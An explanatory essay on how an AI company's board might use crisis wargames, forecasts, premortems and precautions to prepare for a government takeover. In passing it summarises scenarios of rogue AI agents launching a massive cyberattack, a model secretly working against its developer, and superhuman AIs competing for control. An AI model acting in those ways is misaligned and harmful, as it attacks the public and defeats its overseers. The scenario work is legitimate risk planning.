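For several years, researchers have run exercises in which people act out a crisis over advanced AI. The players usually represent governments, and the AI company is one of the problems they have to deal with. A board could use the same format with its own company at the centre, but it would have to estimate separately how likely the events are, because the game can't show that.

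### Who has played these games

One of the older games, Intelligence Rising, simulates a race between the United States and China and between developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators ran 43 games over four years, with almost 200 hours of play, or about four and a half hours per game.

RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter simulations. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* puts their number in the hundreds and lists industry leaders among the intended audience. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is, roughly, AI that can match people at every intellectual task.

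*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, without preparing, and play the senior officials who advise the president on national security. They hear about a crisis and discuss what to recommend, then learn how it has developed and discuss it again.

In that scenario, which RAND ran four times, a huge cyberattack turns out to come from AI agents that nobody controls. Players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many also noted that most of the people who could analyse such an AI work for private companies. Officials could therefore ask an AI company for its staff and records before anyone knew who was responsible.

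*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario closer to nationalisation. Players first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached it and wanted direct government support. Players often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a big advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

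The company in this scenario asked the government to get involved. A real chief executive who asked for classified data or an emergency loan would also give officials a chance to set conditions. A board should therefore decide in advance whether managers may make such a request without its approval.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of another RAND exercise, with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. The players faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. One of the main questions was whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

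*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each one, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the state had funded and publicly backed. To act against the developer, the government would have had to admit a mistake and damage a strategic asset.

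This somewhat supports the idea that a government with a stake in an AI company will hesitate to harm it. But the officials had no reliable way to check what the developer told them about its model, and a real government in that position might want its own people inside the company.

The closest published exercise to a board meeting is probably RAND's scenario for business and civil society. Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026) reports that players took the roles of business and civil society leaders dealing with problems that AI had caused. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise that a Canadian think tank held with the Canadian government in spring 2025, which business people also joined. No published exercise appears to have had an AI company's directors play out a government takeover of their own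 company, though companies may have held such exercises in private.

### Two written scenarios

Other researchers have written stories about the future instead of running games. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI companies to join more or less voluntarily, in an arrangement more like the Defense Department's relationship with its large contractors than a government purchase of the companies.

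*AI 2027*, which a research group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. After China steals one of its models, military and intelligence staff join its security team. Later, a leaked memo suggests that its newest model is working against it, and officials join a committee that oversees the company. In one of the story's two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the computing power of OpenBrain's American rivals to OpenBrain. Those rivals lose more than OpenBrain does, so the board of a company in second or third place shouldn't assume that officials would interfere only with the leader.

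By December 2026 the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but the government had not merged the AI companies into a national project. Another AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, has closer competition and opens in early 2027 with a four-way race. Officials who can choose between several good suppliers have less need to control any one of them, but they also lose less by punishing one.

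### Why a game's outcome is not a probability

Neither the games nor the stories show how often governments would take over AI companies. In the Two Moonshots scenario, a company asked for government support in all six runs, but only because RAND had written the request into the scenario.

Chance events in games have a similar problem, because the designers set the odds. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in an AI Futures Project exercise where each 30-minute round represented a few months. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's goals. If the designers made hostile goals twice as likely, more games would probably end badly, but nobody would learn anything new about real AI.

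At best, a game gives a rough idea of what people like the players might do if a particular crisis happened. To turn that into a probability, a board would also have to estimate the chance of the crisis:

P(crisis and takeover) = P(crisis) × P(takeover given crisis)

Suppose officials take over the company in six out of ten games, and the crisis itself has a 10% chance of happening. The chance of a takeover through that crisis is then 6%, not 60%. Because ten games is a small sample, the true rate among similar groups could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which would put the chance of a takeover through that crisis between about 3% and 9%.

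Players don't face the same consequences as real officials either. They might seize a company because they have no courts or voters to worry about, or leave it alone because a takeover would spoil the discussion. In RAND's games, which have a more modest aim, Smith and colleagues looked for the questions players struggled to answer, the capabilities they wished they had and the plans they thought somebody should write. A board could use a game to learn the same things about its own company.

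### Estimating the risk for an invented company

The company in this example and all its numbers are invented. The company is worth $100 billion, has seven directors, sells its model to businesses and the military, and has signed large contracts for computing.

The chair asks every director to write down privately the chance that the government will gain operational control within three years, with or without owning shares. The directors write 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 20%. The chair reads out the numbers without saying who wrote them. The median is 3%, but the spread matters more at this stage because it shows the directors how much they disagree.

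They then unpack the event into four routes. For each one, they estimate the chance that the trigger happens within three years, and the chance that it leads to operational control:

| Route | Chance of the trigger | Chance of control if it happens | Chance of control by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security incident, such as the theft of a model | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| International crisis | 15% | 25% | 3.75% |
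| Financial failure | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Contract dispute with the government | 40% | 5% | 2% |

If the routes are independent, the company keeps its independence only if it avoids all four. The chance that at least one leads to government control is:

1 − (0.97 × 0.9625 × 0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 11.2%

Simply adding the four results would give 11.75%, which is slightly too high because it counts some futures twice.

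The routes are unlikely to be independent. A war over Taiwan could also bring cyberattacks and an argument over a military contract. If the routes tended to occur together, and the four results stayed the same, the total would be lower than 11.2%. It could be as low as 3.75% if the other three routes led to a takeover only when an international crisis did too. But officials might be bolder if a war and a cyberattack came together than if either came alone, so the directors should check that their estimates allow for this.

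Changing one input at a time shows which disagreements matter. Suppose one director thinks officials would take control in 5% of international crises and another thinks they would do so in 50%. The first director's total is 8.5% and the second's is 14.7%. But lowering the figure for a contract dispute from 5% to 4% reduces the total by less than half a point, so the board shouldn't spend long on that figure.

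The list of routes is probably incomplete. Students and mechanics both gave too little weight to causes missing from a fault tree, so the directors add an "other" route. They give it 3%, about the average of the four named routes, which raises the total to 13.9%.

The estimate has now risen from 3% to almost 14% without any news. Part of the increase may come from unpacking the event into separate routes, so the directors should spend as much time on how the company could get through each trigger without losing control as they spent on how it could lose it. The table can still help them find out why they disagree. A director who thinks the named routes total only 1% would have to cut them by more than nine-tenths on average, and could say which of the eight inputs seem too high.

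The directors can also check their 14% estimate against outside forecasts. The thinly traded Kalshi price of 40% implies about 35% over three years, but it covers any AI company. If one leading company accounts for a little under half of that risk, as Manifold's traders implied for OpenAI, its chance is about 16%, close to the directors' estimate. Forecasts from Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop, which used narrow definitions, were much lower, at 4% for nationalisation and 3% for legal compulsion. The board could reasonably record a range of 3% to 15% and plan for either end being right.

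### Imagining the takeover

The board then does a premortem. The chair says that it is December 2029 and that government appointees run the company. Each director spends ten minutes writing down how this happened, including at least one thing the company did that contributed, so that the directors don't attribute the outcome only to the president.

One director writes that the company signed ten-year computing contracts, ran short of cash and asked the Treasury for a guarantee. Another writes that managers hid the theft of a model for two weeks, so officials no longer believed anything they said. A third writes that several senior researchers thought the company was behaving recklessly and asked the government to step in. The table had no row for requests from staff, so the board adds one.

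A red team then plays the government. It includes a former Pentagon official, a former Senate aide and one of the company's lawyers, and should be able to play a civilian agency too. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that participants in the forecasting workshop gave the military or intelligence agencies a 46% chance of controlling a government-led project if there was one, so a civilian department was about as likely.

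The chair gives the red team a goal, such as unrestricted use of the model within two weeks, and lets the team choose how to reach it. A team told to nationalise the company might spend the afternoon on a law that real officials wouldn't need.

The first turn might begin at 4 p.m. on a Friday with a government letter that orders the company to cut off all foreign users by midnight and doesn't explain why. The directors have 40 minutes to respond. In the second turn, a week later, officials offer to lift the order if the company accepts a government appointee as head of operations. A note-taker records who spoke for the company, what the directors needed to know but couldn't find out, and when they reached a decision. In another version, the company's managers want to ask the government for help, and the board has to decide what they may offer in return.

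An AI model could also play the government. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 test of whether an AI system could credibly simulate a state's behaviour. The system played an opposing state against NATO defence attachés in an imaginary Arctic crisis. A company could use such a system to rehearse many variations of its exercise cheaply before the directors meet. But a hundred runs of one model are much less independent than the opinions of a hundred advisers, so the company would still want former officials in the room.

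### Signs that a route is opening

The officials in Shamir and colleagues' exercises had no clear threshold for calling something a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A board could have the same problem, and should decide in advance which events will trigger a meeting:

| Route | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Security incident | Officials ask for the model's weights or raw records of its use | The board meets within 24 hours |
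| International crisis | Officials start planning to reserve the company's computing power | Lawyers review the relevant emergency powers |
| Financial failure | Cash covers less than a year of computing payments | Managers must propose cuts or new funding |
| Contract dispute | An official sets a written deadline or threatens a blacklisting | The board decides which terms it will refuse |
| Other | A bill would let a regulator appoint the company's managers | The board repeats the whole estimate |

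The board should watch for reassuring signs too. The Cairo Review reports that a US-China dialogue on governing advanced AI models was under discussion at the presidential summit in Beijing in May 2026, largely because of Anthropic's Mythos model. Such a dialogue would let the two governments discuss when companies may release powerful models, before each concluded that only state control was safe. If it made progress, the directors could lower their estimate for the international route.

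A good sign is one that rarely appears unless a takeover is coming. Suppose that 60% of takeovers would follow a written deadline from an official, but only 10% of companies that kept their independence would ever receive one. Starting from the 11.2% estimate, a deadline raises the chance of a takeover to:

(0.112 × 0.6) / (0.112 × 0.6 + 0.888 × 0.1) ≈ 43%

A newspaper article about nationalisation might also come before 60% of takeovers. But if such articles had appeared for half of the companies that stayed independent, an article would raise the estimate only to 13%, so the board could ignore most of them.

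### Decisions that help in several scenarios

A precaution is easier to justify if it helps with more than one route. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), an article from the AI Futures Project, recommends testing a policy by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. Many proposals fail the test because the story runs into difficulties. The directors can do the same with their precautions:

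| Precaution | Security incident | International crisis | Financial failure | Contract dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name people who may answer an urgent order | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Draft court papers | Helps | May help | Little use | Helps |
| Build a way to cut off selected users | Helps | Helps | Little use | May help |
| Hold more cash | May help | May help | Helps | Helps |
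| Appoint a retired general to the board | May help | May help | Little use | May help |

Appointing a retired general does worst, although many boards might think of it first. For the appointment to help in a story, the general has to know the right officials, and those officials have to be still in office and willing to listen.

**Who may answer an urgent order.** The board names the chief executive, the general counsel and one outside director, each with a deputy. Any two of them may accept a temporary restriction for up to 72 hours. Only the full board may hand over the model's weights, give officials seats on the board or accept a government appointee as a manager. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), which draws on five tabletop exercises, interviews and earlier research, recommends that leading AI developers have formal routes for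 reporting risks upwards. In this exercise, the route has to work at night and on weekends, even when the chief executive can't be reached.

Before any demands arrive, the company's lawyers sort the possible ones into three groups: those it will obey, those it will obey while suing to overturn them, and those it will ask a judge to block before it has to comply. An order to suspend a product might belong in the second group, because the company can restore the product if it wins. An order to hand over model weights belongs in the third, because no judge can be sure afterwards that every copy has been deleted. The lawyers should also say which refusals could be crimes. In every case, the company asks officials to put the demand in writing and name the law behind it.

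A system for cutting off selected users costs more to build than papers cost to draft, but it might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans after the export order in June 2026. If the company can't afford a full system, it could start with its largest customers, who already have contracts and named contacts.

**How safety work continues.** The board lists the safety work that should continue no matter who is in charge, such as testing models before release, watching for misuse and controlling access to the weights. Each task needs written instructions and two people who can do it. Some government help might make the company safer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models' weights. The board could therefore offer to cooperate on security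 while resisting demands for control.

If much of an AI company's value is in its employees' heads, as jhallard argues, writing down good instructions makes the company easier to take over and weakens its bargaining position. A board that cares most about independence might keep the instructions short. But if officials took over anyway, the people running a powerful model might not know how to run it safely, which seems much worse. The company could reduce the problem by writing in detail about how it tests and monitors its models, and less about how it trains them.

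**What to tell staff and customers.** Staff will want to know whether they still have jobs, whether the company will pay them and whether they may talk to officials. Customers will ask whether the service will continue and who can see their data. The company can draft most of the answers in advance and leave gaps for details it doesn't yet know. Shamir and colleagues found that officials thought it more useful to give the people most exposed specific, practical information than to issue broad warnings or say nothing. The drafts shouldn't promise that nothing will change, because the company may not be able to keep its word.

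### The second estimate, and who does the work

At the end of the day, each director privately writes down a second estimate. In this example, the estimates are 2%, 3%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 12% and 15%. The median has doubled to 6%, and the range has narrowed from 19 points to 13. Neither change proves that the directors have become more accurate, since a vivid afternoon with a red team could raise anyone's estimate. They should repeat the estimate a month later, when the scenario is less fresh in their minds, and keep all three sets of numbers.

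The board then names one person in the minutes as responsible for the precautions. The general counsel is a sensible choice, because most of the first tasks are legal, but an outside director should check the work. The board gives each task a deadline and a budget, and schedules a review for six months later, or sooner if any of the agreed warning signs appears.

The exercise needn't be expensive. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how a group concerned with animal welfare adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise for 19 players, who finished four rounds in three hours. The organisers first ran the original to learn how it worked, then tried a new scenario and revised the game again. A company should likewise hold at least one rehearsal with staff, so that the directors don't spend their day learning the rules.

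Suppose the exercise costs $400,000, mostly for lawyers, former officials and a facilitator, and that losing operational control would cost shareholders $30 billion. Even if the three-year chance is only 1%, the expected loss is $300 million. The exercise pays for itself if it reduces that loss by about 0.13%. Some of the precautions, particularly holding extra cash, would cost far more, so the board should judge each of those separately.

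The exercise could fail in several ways. The directors might prepare for a repeat of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic because they remember it best. Someone might put the 11.2% in a presentation without the guesses behind it, and readers could mistake it for a measurement. Officials might learn from a leak which terms the board would accept. Perhaps most likely, everyone could find the day fascinating and then return to their usual work without acting on it. A deadline for each task makes it easier to notice if nothing is being done.

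To test whether the exercise worked, the company should run one unannounced drill before it and another three months after it. This gives a quicker answer than waiting to see whether a takeover happens, and even three years without one would show little, because that was the most likely outcome anyway. In each drill, an assistant to the chair phones the general counsel on a Saturday evening, says that it is a drill and reads out an invented order, which is different each time. The assistant records how long somebody with authority takes to reply, and whether that person knows which demands need a vote of the full board. If the response time falls from nine hours to two, the company has improved at something it would need in a real crisis. An outside lawyer could also grade the quality of both replies without knowing which came first.
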